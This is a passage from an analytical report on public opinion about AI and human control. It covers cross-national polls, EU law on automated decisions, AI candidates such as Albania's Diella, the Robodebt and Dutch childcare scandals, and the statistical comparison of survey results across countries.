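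Respondents could call every goal extremely important, so the poll does not show what they would give up for human control. They also had to decide what the phrase meant. Some probably took it to mean being able to switch off a dangerous system. Others may have thought it meant that a human should decide their benefit claim, or that elected politicians should have power over AI companies. One respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* and also worried about self-driving trucks taking his job.

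Questions that force a choice between worries suggest that losing control of AI is a common worry but often not the main one. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that when voters were asked whether economic disruption or AI "falling out of human control" worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption.

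Both fears can lead people to want human control, but for different reasons. Someone who fears rogue AI might be satisfied if a company's engineers could always shut the AI down. That would not reassure someone who fears what the company might do with the AI. They would presumably want a regulator or a court to have power over the company.

Poll results also differ on how far Americans would go to prevent such harm. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. In the Quinnipiac poll a year later, which offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development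 rather than stop it. As with the polls on replacing politicians, many more people accept a drastic proposal when it is offered alone than choose it over milder ones.

Support for some regulation seems to hold up when questions mention the downsides. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, mostly asked American voters to choose between policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reports that voters preferred mandatory safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

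Pollsters in other countries have asked about related fears, but seldom in the same words. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, close to the American figure. But 29% were "very" concerned, compared with 38% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll.

*Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most residents of six countries see AI as a threat to humanity"), published by the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az in September 2026, summarises a Politico poll conducted in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the US. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% of respondents called the risk of AI destroying humanity almost inevitable, substantial or moderate. On average, 25.8% chose "moderate", so only about 30% to 40% chose one of the two stronger answers.

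In the same poll, between 45% and 51% of people in each country thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models for the benefits they could bring. Caution had a clear lead, but a much narrower one than the figures on human control or safety standards would suggest. The question reminded people that slowing down could mean giving up some of those benefits.

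All six of those countries are western, and opinion there differs from opinion in much of the world. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, but worry was high in western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). We therefore can't assume that eight in ten people worldwide share the Americans' priority.

People who are optimistic about AI may still want humans in control, as people in China and Taiwan did for life-and-death decisions in the survey on military AI. Indonesians and Nigerians who are enthusiastic about AI could likewise see human control as too obvious to worry about.

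### Opinions after learning and discussion

Most people answer these polls without having thought much about regulation, and using AI may not make them much better informed. In a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026, reported in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, using AI seemed to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

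Citizens' panels are a way to find out what people would think if they knew more. Organisers recruit a varied group, partly by lot, and give its members time to question experts and discuss the subject before they make recommendations. Belgium held one in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU, and asked 60 citizens to develop a view on how the EU should handle AI.

Recommendations from such a panel show what a mixed group can agree on after hearing objections, which a government may find more useful than a thousand quick poll answers. But 60 people are too few to measure national opinion, since even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The final text also doesn't show how many members changed their minds, and the organisers' choice of speakers can affect what the group concludes.

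Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses deliberative polls to measure changes in opinion. Participants answer the same questions before and after reading balanced briefing material, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Researchers can compare them with a control group that only answers the questions, to separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news.

In October 2023, the lab and Facebook's owner, Meta, held such a forum on how AI chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. Most participants accepted chatbots that seem human and that use past conversations to improve their answers, provided users know. Meta has a commercial interest in both features, though the condition that users know matches the wish for disclosure that Ipsos found.

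A forum on chatbots cannot show whether deliberation changes people's views on human control over government decisions. People can switch off a chatbot that seems too human, which they can't do with a system that assesses their benefit claims. A later Stanford forum, with participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, was more relevant because it dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. However, it still concerned users' control over a product.

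Deliberation could move opinion either way. People who learn how often human officials make mistakes might become more willing to let software decide. They might also learn that human reviewers often miss the software's errors, and then either demand better reviews or stop seeing the point of them. Trust fell among Wuttke and colleagues' respondents after they read about the drawbacks of AI, which suggests that the choice of briefing material would matter a great deal.

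### What European law requires

Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the EU's approach comes closest to the combination of safety, government authority and international rules that their respondents liked best. They did not ask about human control, so a comparison on that point has to start from the law itself.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is still allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. The exception for national law lets a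 country automate decisions about benefits, as Finland has done.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone sign each decision if that person merely follows the software.

Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and many that police and courts use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric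 data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for the police.

The AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR cover different systems. Kela's child benefit software follows fixed rules that humans wrote, so it probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI, but Article 22 applies because its decisions are fully automated. A system that only recommends refusing a claim could be high-risk under the AI Act even if a caseworker makes every decision.

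Neither law gives people a general right to have a human decide. A system that makes the decision itself can satisfy Article 14 as long as a human can step in, and Article 22 allows full automation under its exceptions. If most people in the EU prefer a human to decide, as the Swiss did in 2023, these laws require less human control than they want, even if the required oversight works in practice.

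The gap is widest in warfare. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for international rules in warfare, and most people insist that a human should make the final decision there.

The EU has also come under pressure to loosen these laws. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In the same package, it proposed rewording Article 22 to make clearer when organisations may use fully automated decisions. The Commission said the changes would cut costs and help European companies innovate. A month later, Germans in the seven-country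 experiment preferred safety to innovation by 21 points.

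## Elections, scandals and workplaces: evidence from real use

Elections, protests and lawsuits show what people do when software has power over them, or when a candidate proposes giving it power. There are few such cases, and most became known because they were odd or went badly wrong. Kela's software awards child benefit every night without making the news, so the publicised cases probably make automation look more troublesome than it usually is.

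### Candidates who promised to listen to AI

In April 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a suburb of Tokyo. In a speech outside a railway station, he called for AI to "determine policies by gathering city data" (SoraNews24, 2018). He had run before and lost, according to Datanami's *Next Up for AI* (2018), and this time the face of his campaign was a metallic, slightly female avatar.

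Matsuda came last of three candidates in Tama. The election register of the Japan Research Institute for Local Government, which lists him rather than an AI as the candidate, gives him 4,013 votes. The incumbent, Hiroyuki Abe, received 34,603 and the other challenger, Toshihiko Takahashi, 4,457. Takahashi did slightly better without an AI, so many of Matsuda's voters may just have wanted somebody other than Abe. Turnout was 36%, so only about 3% of the electorate voted for Matsuda. Tama had an AI candidacy again in 2022, and Abe won again. A Tama council document shows that he was starting his fourth term by June of that year.

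Two more candidates tried something similar in 2024. Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Voters could discuss policy online with an AI version of him, local volunteers would judge the resulting proposals, and Endacott would vote in parliament as they wished. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran in the mayoral primary and promised to let a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) make the decisions.

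| Election | What the AI would do | Votes | Who would legally have held office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, 2018 | Set policy from city data | 4,013 (9.3%) | Matsuda |
| Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | Collect residents' views and ideas | 179 (0.3%) | Endacott |
| Mayor of Cheyenne (primary), 2024 | Make all the decisions | 327 (about 3%) | Miller |

AI Steve would mostly have assisted, while VIC would have governed, with Miller signing whatever it decided. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person qualified to vote could run for office, and Miller appeared on the ballot as himself. If he had won, only his promise to voters would have bound him to follow VIC's decisions.

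VIC ran on software from OpenAI, which blocked the bot during the campaign for breaking its rules against political campaigning. If VIC had been making the mayor's decisions, OpenAI could therefore have shut it off in the middle of a term without asking anyone in Cheyenne. Wuttke and colleagues did not test this kind of dependency.

These results are weak evidence of how many people would tolerate some role for AI in politics. In the 2021 poll on replacing some members of parliament, about a third of Britons were in favour, roughly a hundred times AI Steve's share of the vote in Brighton. Voters could pick only one candidate, and a person who liked the idea might still have cared more about which party formed the government. Candidates without a party or much money also usually do badly. An established party that offered to give AI a say would be a much better test.

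### Albania's AI minister

Albania went further and gave an AI the title of minister. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state's information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member who would oversee public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025).

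Diella appears to have much less legal power than its title suggests. Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for election to parliament to become a minister, but only adult citizens are eligible, so a program does not seem to qualify. The Indian news site Firstpost reports that legal experts have questioned Diella's status. According to the German broadcaster DW, Rama is directly responsible for the virtual minister.

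Rama said that the ministries would hand the power to award tenders to the AI step by step, but the government did not say at the time how much human oversight it would have. Nearly a year later, in August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described monitoring purchases and evaluating tenders as future tasks for Diella. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had started making decisions autonomously.

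Experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations gave a more favourable assessment in December 2025, according to Charter97 (2026). They wrote that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although they called Albania's overall compliance with EU standards in this area "problematic". This is hard to reconcile with the other reports. Diella may already help officials with tenders in ways that outsiders can't see. If so, officials are still making the decisions, and the promise of a minister that can't be bribed has not been tested.

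In Bovens's terms, Rama is the account giver. AKSHI, which runs the system, also reports directly to him, according to Anliker of the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. Parliament should be one of the account holders, but its first chance to ask questions led to no scrutiny. On 18 September 2025, Rama gave Diella the floor, and an avatar in traditional costume told lawmakers, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks. Fortune (2025) reports that the session ended after 25 minutes and that the opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. The opposition claimed that the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how.

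The suspicion looked less far-fetched a few months later, when prosecutors accused senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The Albanian news site Alfapress, relaying a New York Times report, says the case has raised the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption. An expert quoted in the same report said, however, that the government had not interfered with the investigation. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, Sula (2026) more harshly calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

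The case gives people who distrust politicians a concrete reason not to welcome software as an honest official, because the accused ran the agency that built it. Human prosecutors brought the accusations as part of a wider campaign that has implicated Albania's deputy prime minister.

Nobody appears to have published a representative poll of Albanians about Diella. The protest in parliament is weak evidence of public opinion, because the opposition also disputed the legitimacy of the election that returned Rama to power and might have protested against any cabinet he presented. Many Albanians may like Diella as a guide to online services without wanting it to award contracts, or may regard its ministerial title as a publicity stunt.

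Diella still had the title of minister in September 2026. At Diella's first anniversary, the agency that built it was under investigation (ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026)). On 25 September, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). The government plans to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026. The Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault says these will transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses in debates, so they would assist members rather than govern.

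### Three automated systems that failed

Governments have caused far more harm with much simpler technology. The UK's exam-grading algorithm, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are probably the best-known failures of automated government decisions. The UK algorithm was a statistical model, and Robodebt used arithmetic. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, and much of the damage there came from harsh rules that humans applied.

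When the pandemic forced schools in England to cancel exams in 2020, teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ministers had told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep results in line with earlier years, so its model largely ignored the teachers' grades for most classes. It predicted the spread of grades from the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted this for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the grades according to the teachers' rankings. A brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could miss a top grade regardless of her own achievements. Pupils in very small classes, which are more common in private schools, received the grades their teachers had submitted.

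On 13 August 2020, about 39% of A-level grades in England came out lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils, some of whom had lost university places, protested in the streets and chanted abuse at the algorithm used to set the grades. Ofqual, the exam regulator, published rules for appeals and withdrew them within hours. Four days after the results, the government gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever those were higher.

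The reversal does not clearly show a preference for human judgement, because the teachers' grades were also more generous. After it, nearly two-fifths of A-level grades were A or A*, up from about a quarter in 2019. Pupils had good reason to prefer their teachers' grades even if they had no objection to algorithms. A better test would have compared the model with teachers who graded just as strictly.

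From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used a system known as Robodebt to find people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported, the system treated the difference as unreported income.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits for the second half. The calculation gives

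26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would then conclude that she had hidden A$13,000, and she would owe money unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips that were several years old. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, they left most of that work to the people who received the letters.

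In November 2019, the government conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It later promised to refund A$721 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It criticised senior civil servants and several ministers, and found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister at the start and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding. A separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

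**Dutch childcare benefits.** The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious mistakes and ordered many to repay all the childcare benefit they had received, sometimes over small errors such as a missing signature. From 2013, a model trained on past cases scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told why the model had picked them. Other parents came under suspicion through ordinary fraud investigations that did not depend on the model.

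In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing such a strict law and judges for upholding it for years. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority for processing personal data in a discriminatory way, and the state has paid billions of euros in compensation.

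### Who took the blame

In all three cases, inquiries and the public held people and institutions responsible. In August 2020, Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the exam results, but few critics accepted that the algorithm alone was to blame. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's most senior civil servant lost his job, while the education secretary stayed in his post for another year. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that the basic mistake was to believe the public would ever accept such a system.

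This counts against the idea of a responsibility gap, but only for the kind of software involved. Matthias exempted programs made of explicit rules, and anyone who looked at Robodebt's formula could see why it was wrong. The commission found that government lawyers had raised doubts before the scheme began. The Dutch model is closer to what Matthias had in mind, but the inquiry could still blame the people who chose nationality as a factor, wrote the rules on repayment and ignored years of complaints.

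The harder problem was that many people shared responsibility. The Dutch inquiry held all three branches of government responsible, and prosecutors decided against a criminal case over the tax authority's conduct. A parent who wanted one person held accountable for her ruin would have been disappointed, though probably for much the same reasons as in a scandal that didn't involve computers.

Humans took part in each system, but mostly where they could not prevent mistakes. Teachers supplied the rankings but had no say over the spread of grades. Dutch officials reviewed the risky applications without knowing what made them risky. The British data protection regulator's draft guidance would hardly count that as meaningful involvement. The labels "automated" and "human-reviewed" therefore reveal little about whether anyone could correct an error.

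English pupils forced a correction in four days, while welfare recipients in Australia and parents in the Netherlands needed years. The pupils all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' grades and their friends' results. Debt letters arrived one at a time, and many recipients assumed that they had made a mistake themselves. Pupils also had middle-class parents, schools and newspapers on their side. So a lack of protest against an automated system doesn't show that it works well or that the people subject to it accept it.

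### Public opinion after the failures

No published survey appears to have asked the same question about algorithms in government before and after any of these scandals, so we can't tell how much the scandals changed opinion. Shortly after the exam results, 53% of adults in a YouGov poll for BCS, the British professional body for computing, said they had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms to make judgements about them, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

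Voters did not clearly punish the governments either. Two months after the Dutch cabinet resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat in the general election, and he stayed in office. In Australia, the governing coalition won in 2019 while Robodebt was still running and lost in 2022, after the refunds. Voters in both countries were also weighing the pandemic and many other issues, so the results don't show that people were indifferent. They suggest that anger about an automated system can bring down ministers through parliament, the courts and the press without changing many votes.

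### Working for an algorithm

A field experiment in the United States tested more directly whether personal experience of an algorithm's decisions changes what people want from government. In a February 2023 survey on social issues, researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a predictive algorithm should replace humans in decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and who gets parole. Most workers opposed this, especially for decisions that punish people.

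The researchers then offered 2,375 of them a second job. Workers could be assigned either to rate comments, which paid $3, or to sort texts, which paid $1. Three days later, those who accepted were told which task they had been given and that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen it. In fact, the researchers randomly assigned both the task and the stated decision-maker, and everyone did the same work under different labels. Four to seven days after that, 1,502 workers completed a third survey, which appeared to come from an unrelated employer and asked again about algorithms in government.

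Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to participants' views on AI in government, whether it had given them the better job or the worse one. At the end, 73% of those with an algorithmic boss correctly recalled having one, so a failure to notice does not explain the result.

People assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied with their task and put less effort into it than people assigned by a human. They may also have made more mistakes, though that difference is less certain. One complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally". People can evidently resent an algorithm's decision about them without concluding that governments should avoid algorithms, and a pollster who asked only about policy would have missed the resentment.

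This is evidence against the idea that people will come to accept AI in government as they get used to it elsewhere. It also doesn't support the opposite idea, that bad experiences will turn them against it. But the experience was very mild. Workers lost at most $2, once, to a private employer they could easily leave, whereas a parent whose child benefit stops can't apply to another government. The researchers suggest studying people whom a public system has approved or refused, for example for a visa or a benefit.

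Information had more effect than experience. Workers had to read experts' predictions about either fashion or AI, and the predictions about AI were either mostly positive or mostly negative. Compared with reading about fashion, reading positive predictions about AI raised support by 12 percentage points for letting it decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while reading negative ones lowered support by 8 points. Positive predictions persuaded even workers who had started out sceptical, which suggests that many people's opinions were not yet firm. Only 15% of the workers knew of ChatGPT at the time, and opinions may have become firmer since.

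However, the comments made little difference for parole and restraining orders, which were also among the decisions for which workers had been least willing to accept an algorithm.

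## Why countries differ and how far their answers can be compared

National averages can be far apart even when most of the disagreement is between people in the same country. Surveys can also make countries look more different than they are, because pollsters have to translate questions and can't reach everyone equally well.

### How researchers divide the variation

Researchers measure disagreement with the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. They can split it into a part between countries and a part between people in the same country. Jungherr and colleagues did this for support for military AI in nine countries, averaging each person's ratings of six uses on a scale from 1 to 7. The variance was 0.079 between countries and 1.57 within them, so the share between countries was

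0.079 / (0.079 + 1.57) = 0.048,

or about 5%.

The square roots of these variances show that a country typically differs from the overall average by about 0.28 points on the scale, and a person from their country's average by about 1.25. Answers overlap a great deal even between the two most different countries, Britain (average about 4.6) and China (about 5.4). If you picked one person at random from each, the Briton would be more supportive about a third of the time.

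The researchers then adjusted for individual attitudes, such as how beneficial people think AI is, and for age, gender and education. This cut the variance between countries by 48%, to 0.041. Countries therefore differ partly because they have different proportions of AI enthusiasts and of people who accept military force. Chinese respondents, for example, rated AI's benefits about one point higher than Germans did. In the model, each extra point is associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, which is nearly all of the roughly half-point difference in support between the two countries.

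The 48% reduction in variance narrows the typical difference only from 0.28 points to 0.20, and nine countries are too few to estimate either variance precisely. A person's attitudes also depend partly on where they live. If a government praises AI for years and its citizens come to agree, the model counts their support as an effect of individual attitudes, although the cause is national.

### Why three studies seem to disagree

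In the 16-country study of algorithms in government, the share of people who accepted most of the suggested reasons ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. Yet Sidhu and colleagues attributed only about 2% of the variance to differences between countries.

These figures are compatible because people within each country disagree with one another so much. Suppose half of all respondents lived in a country where 44% say yes and half in one where 67% do. Each country would be 11.5 points from the overall average, which gives a variance between countries of 0.115² ≈ 0.013. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is about 0.25 when opinion is evenly split, so the share between countries would be only about 5%. Most of the 16 countries were between the two extremes, which makes the real share smaller.

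Sidhu and colleagues also say that age, education, gender and income explain most of the variation across countries. The 2% figure shows that people within each country vary a lot, but it doesn't establish that claim. France and Italy could still differ for reasons unrelated to the ages or incomes of their populations.

Country appears to matter much more in a larger study, *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026). It analysed answers collected online in July and August 2023 from 30,994 people in 35 countries. Respondents said whether they would use AI in four roles. On average across countries, 76% would use an AI companion for day-to-day tasks, 61% would talk through a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, 50% would let an AI teach their child and 45% would let an AI doctor diagnose them. National figures for the AI doctor ranged from 26% to 71%.

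The researchers adjusted for gender, loneliness, anxiety, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. After this, the most and least willing countries were still nearly 30 percentage points apart. That is at least as large as the effect of trust in online information, the strongest individual predictor, which made a difference of up to 24 points between people with fairly high and fairly low trust. (The paper contradicts itself about which end of its trust scale means more trust, so that result needs checking.)

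The adjustment reduced the variance between countries by 28%, from 0.75 to 0.54 on the model's scale. This should narrow the gaps by only about 15%. The unadjusted gaps were between 38 and 53 points, so the adjusted gap may well be wider than 30 points for some roles.

Yankouskaya and colleagues also report that 52% of the variance reflects "strong clustering", a figure that combines differences between countries with differences between individuals, each of whom answered four questions. We can work out the countries' share of the variance from the published figures. In this kind of model, the remaining variance is fixed at about 3.29. If people and countries together account for 52% of the total, their combined variance is 3.29 × 0.52 / 0.48 ≈ 3.56, and the total is about 6.85. The variance between countries is 0.54, or about 8% of the total.

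| Study | Countries and date | Gap between highest and lowest country | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidhu and colleagues | 16, in 2019–20 | 23 percentage points | About 2% |
| Jungherr and colleagues | 9, in 2026 | About 0.8 points on a seven-point scale | About 5% |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | 35, in 2023 | Nearly 30 percentage points after adjustment | About 8% after adjustment |

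The studies disagree much less than their headlines suggest. In all three, the great majority of the variation is between people in the same country.

The remaining difference has several likely causes. The 16 countries were Canada and 15 in Europe, while the 35 included Egypt, India and Saudi Arabia. The gap between the highest and lowest countries also tends to grow as researchers add more of them. With 35 countries, the gap would be about 40% wider than with nine, even if the underlying variation between countries were the same. Jungherr and colleagues also adjusted for opinions about AI itself, which are closely related to opinions about military AI. Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted mainly for people's moods and general outlook, which is probably why they explained less of the difference.

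Participants in the 35-country study also said what they would choose for themselves. Someone who lives far from a good doctor may welcome an AI diagnosis and still object to software that refuses benefit claims.

### Trust in government and distrust of politicians

People who trust their government expect more from its use of AI, but the OECD found that countries where more people trust public institutions are not consistently more optimistic about it. In Norway and Iceland, as well as in Latvia and Slovakia, more than 40% of people had no confidence in any of the six outcomes the survey covered.

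A pattern among individuals can disappear or reverse among countries. In a made-up example, 70% of people in country A trust the government. Of those, 30% are optimistic about its use of AI, compared with 10% of the rest. In country B, only 30% trust the government, but 50% of them are optimistic, as are 25% of the rest. Trusting people are more optimistic in both countries, yet overall optimism is higher in country B, where fewer people trust the government (32.5%, compared with 24% in country A).

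Something other than trust must then raise or lower optimism across a whole country. Perhaps people who are used to competent officials have less to gain from replacing them, but the survey didn't test this.

A more specific kind of trust predicts optimism better. People who expected their government to regulate new technology appropriately were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than similar people in the same country who did not. The pattern also seems to hold between countries, at least at the extremes. In Switzerland and South Korea, the most optimistic countries, 60% and 54% expected appropriate regulation, compared with between 26% and 33% in Estonia, Ireland, Latvia and Slovakia, which were all among the most sceptical. The two questions are similar, though, since both are about whether the government will handle technology well.

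Latvians and Slovaks were no keener on AI than most, despite their distrust of politicians. This counts against the idea that such distrust makes people want AI instead, although they were judging AI that their own governments would run. The idea fits better with the 2021 poll on giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, in which Spain and Italy were the most supportive European countries. Testing it would require asking that question, or a similar one, in many more countries. In a study of eight European countries by Pham and colleagues, people in the less complete democracies trusted government bodies more and also had a more positive attitude to AI, which is evidence against the idea.

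### Wealth, democracy and experience with AI

People in poorer countries tend to view AI more favourably. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) examined whether political systems could help explain this. It used a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, carried out for the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. It compared each country's average with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10.

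People in less democratic countries accepted and trusted AI more. Taking democracy into account reduced the difference between emerging and advanced economies by 35% to 40%. After adjustment for income, education, age, gender and knowledge of AI, acceptance and trust were about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale in a country with a democracy score five points higher, though the difference in trust could be due to chance. The results were similar with democracy scores from 2017, so AI's recent effects on politics can't be the whole explanation.

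Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions may stop demanding explanations or may defer more to authority. They have only national averages, which do not test either idea. Their fullest model uses 11 characteristics to explain differences among just 47 countries, so the patterns it finds could easily be due to chance.

Experience with AI accounts for more of the pattern. Adjusting only for people's knowledge of AI, training in it and confidence in using it shrank the link between democracy and acceptance by about three-quarters. The OECD found something similar among individuals. People who felt able to explain AI to others were confident about an average of 0.74 more outcomes than people who did not know what it was, a difference about as large as the one associated with confidence in regulation.

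But people who like AI are also more likely to learn about it. If online panels in poorer countries reach mostly educated city-dwellers, they will show both high knowledge of AI and high acceptance, whatever the rest of the population thinks.

Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people accept AI doctors and teachers more readily where human ones are scarce. This is still a guess, because their model didn't include any national characteristics. They recommend that future studies add income, democracy and trust in institutions.

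### Culture

Some researchers think that people in different cultures want different things from AI. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), a Stanford University study, Ge and colleagues asked people to imagine their ideal AI. Chinese respondents cared less about controlling AI, and more about feeling connected to it, than European Americans did. African Americans' answers resembled those of both groups.

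The researchers trace this to two ways of thinking about oneself, as an independent person who acts on the world or as part of a web of relationships. If they are right, a survey with questions only about human control could miss what many Chinese people care about most. However, the study was about people's ideal AI, not decisions by the state. Chinese respondents in the military survey also wanted human control over life-and-death decisions, though less strongly than Europeans. The African American results show that a country can contain several cultures.

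Culture could also affect what people expect of a particular job. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes research that links fear of AI to a mismatch between what people expect of a job and what they think AI can do. If this is right, people who expect a judge to be compassionate should fear an AI judge more than people who mainly expect a judge to apply the rules.

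Yankouskaya and colleagues propose a different cultural explanation, that people used to firm rules might find a rule-following machine more acceptable. They note that Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China, which were among the most willing countries, have strict social norms, while France, Sweden and the UK, among the least willing, leave more to individual judgement. But the first group is also poorer, less democratic or both, and its governments promote AI as a route to national progress. Comparing the two groups can't separate these explanations. When Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for how individualistic each country is, the link between democracy and acceptance remained.

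If culture produced a stable national attitude to AI, countries should also rank about the same from one survey to the next. The UK ranked near the bottom in both the 35-country study and the military survey. France ranked near the bottom on AI companions and doctors and last on algorithms in government, but it was more favourable to military AI than the UK or Germany.

The same personal trait can also matter more in one place than another. PsyPost's *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* describes research in which people's sense of closeness to others did not reliably predict their willingness to give roles to AI worldwide, but mattered more in some cultures.

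### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

These explanations hold only if the differences are real, and translation alone can create a difference or hide one. Jungherr and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in German, and the polling company translated it into English and then from English into the other languages. Linguists who had not worked on the translations checked them, but some differences remained. The German version states that AI will destroy many jobs and that unchecked AI will threaten humanity, while the English version states that AI "is likely to cause" widespread job losses and that unchecked AI "could" threaten humanity.

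People should agree less readily with the stronger statements, and Germans did. Their agreement averaged 4.49 out of 7 on jobs and 5.03 on the threat to humanity, compared with 5.36 and 5.60 in the UK. Germans may really be less worried about AI, but these answers can't show how much less.

Researchers can check for some of these problems with a statistical test of measurement invariance, which is a bit like checking thermometers from different countries. First, they should all measure temperature rather than humidity. Second, a degree should be the same size on each, so that you can compare how much the temperature rises from morning to afternoon in each country. Third, they should share the same zero, because otherwise you can't tell which country is hotter.

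The military survey passed the first two checks. It failed the third when the researchers combined all six uses into one score, and only just passed when they scored lethal and non-lethal uses separately. It is therefore fairly good evidence that, within each country, people who see more benefits in AI are more supportive of military AI. The ranking of countries on the combined score is less certain. For the same reason, part of the 5% of variance between countries may come from the questionnaire.

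Some of the other scores had a more basic problem. The researchers measured trust in major powers by averaging trust in the US, China and Russia. In Germany, people who trusted one of these countries tended to trust the others, but in China the answers were only weakly related. The consistency score was 0.77 in Germany and 0.30 in China, out of a possible 1. For Chinese respondents, the average mixes trust in their own country with trust in its main rival.

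In the 35-country study, answers about all four roles seemed to reflect one general willingness to rely on AI, but the researchers tested this on the countries combined. They acknowledge that people may have understood "companion" differently, as an assistant that organises the day or as something closer to a friend.

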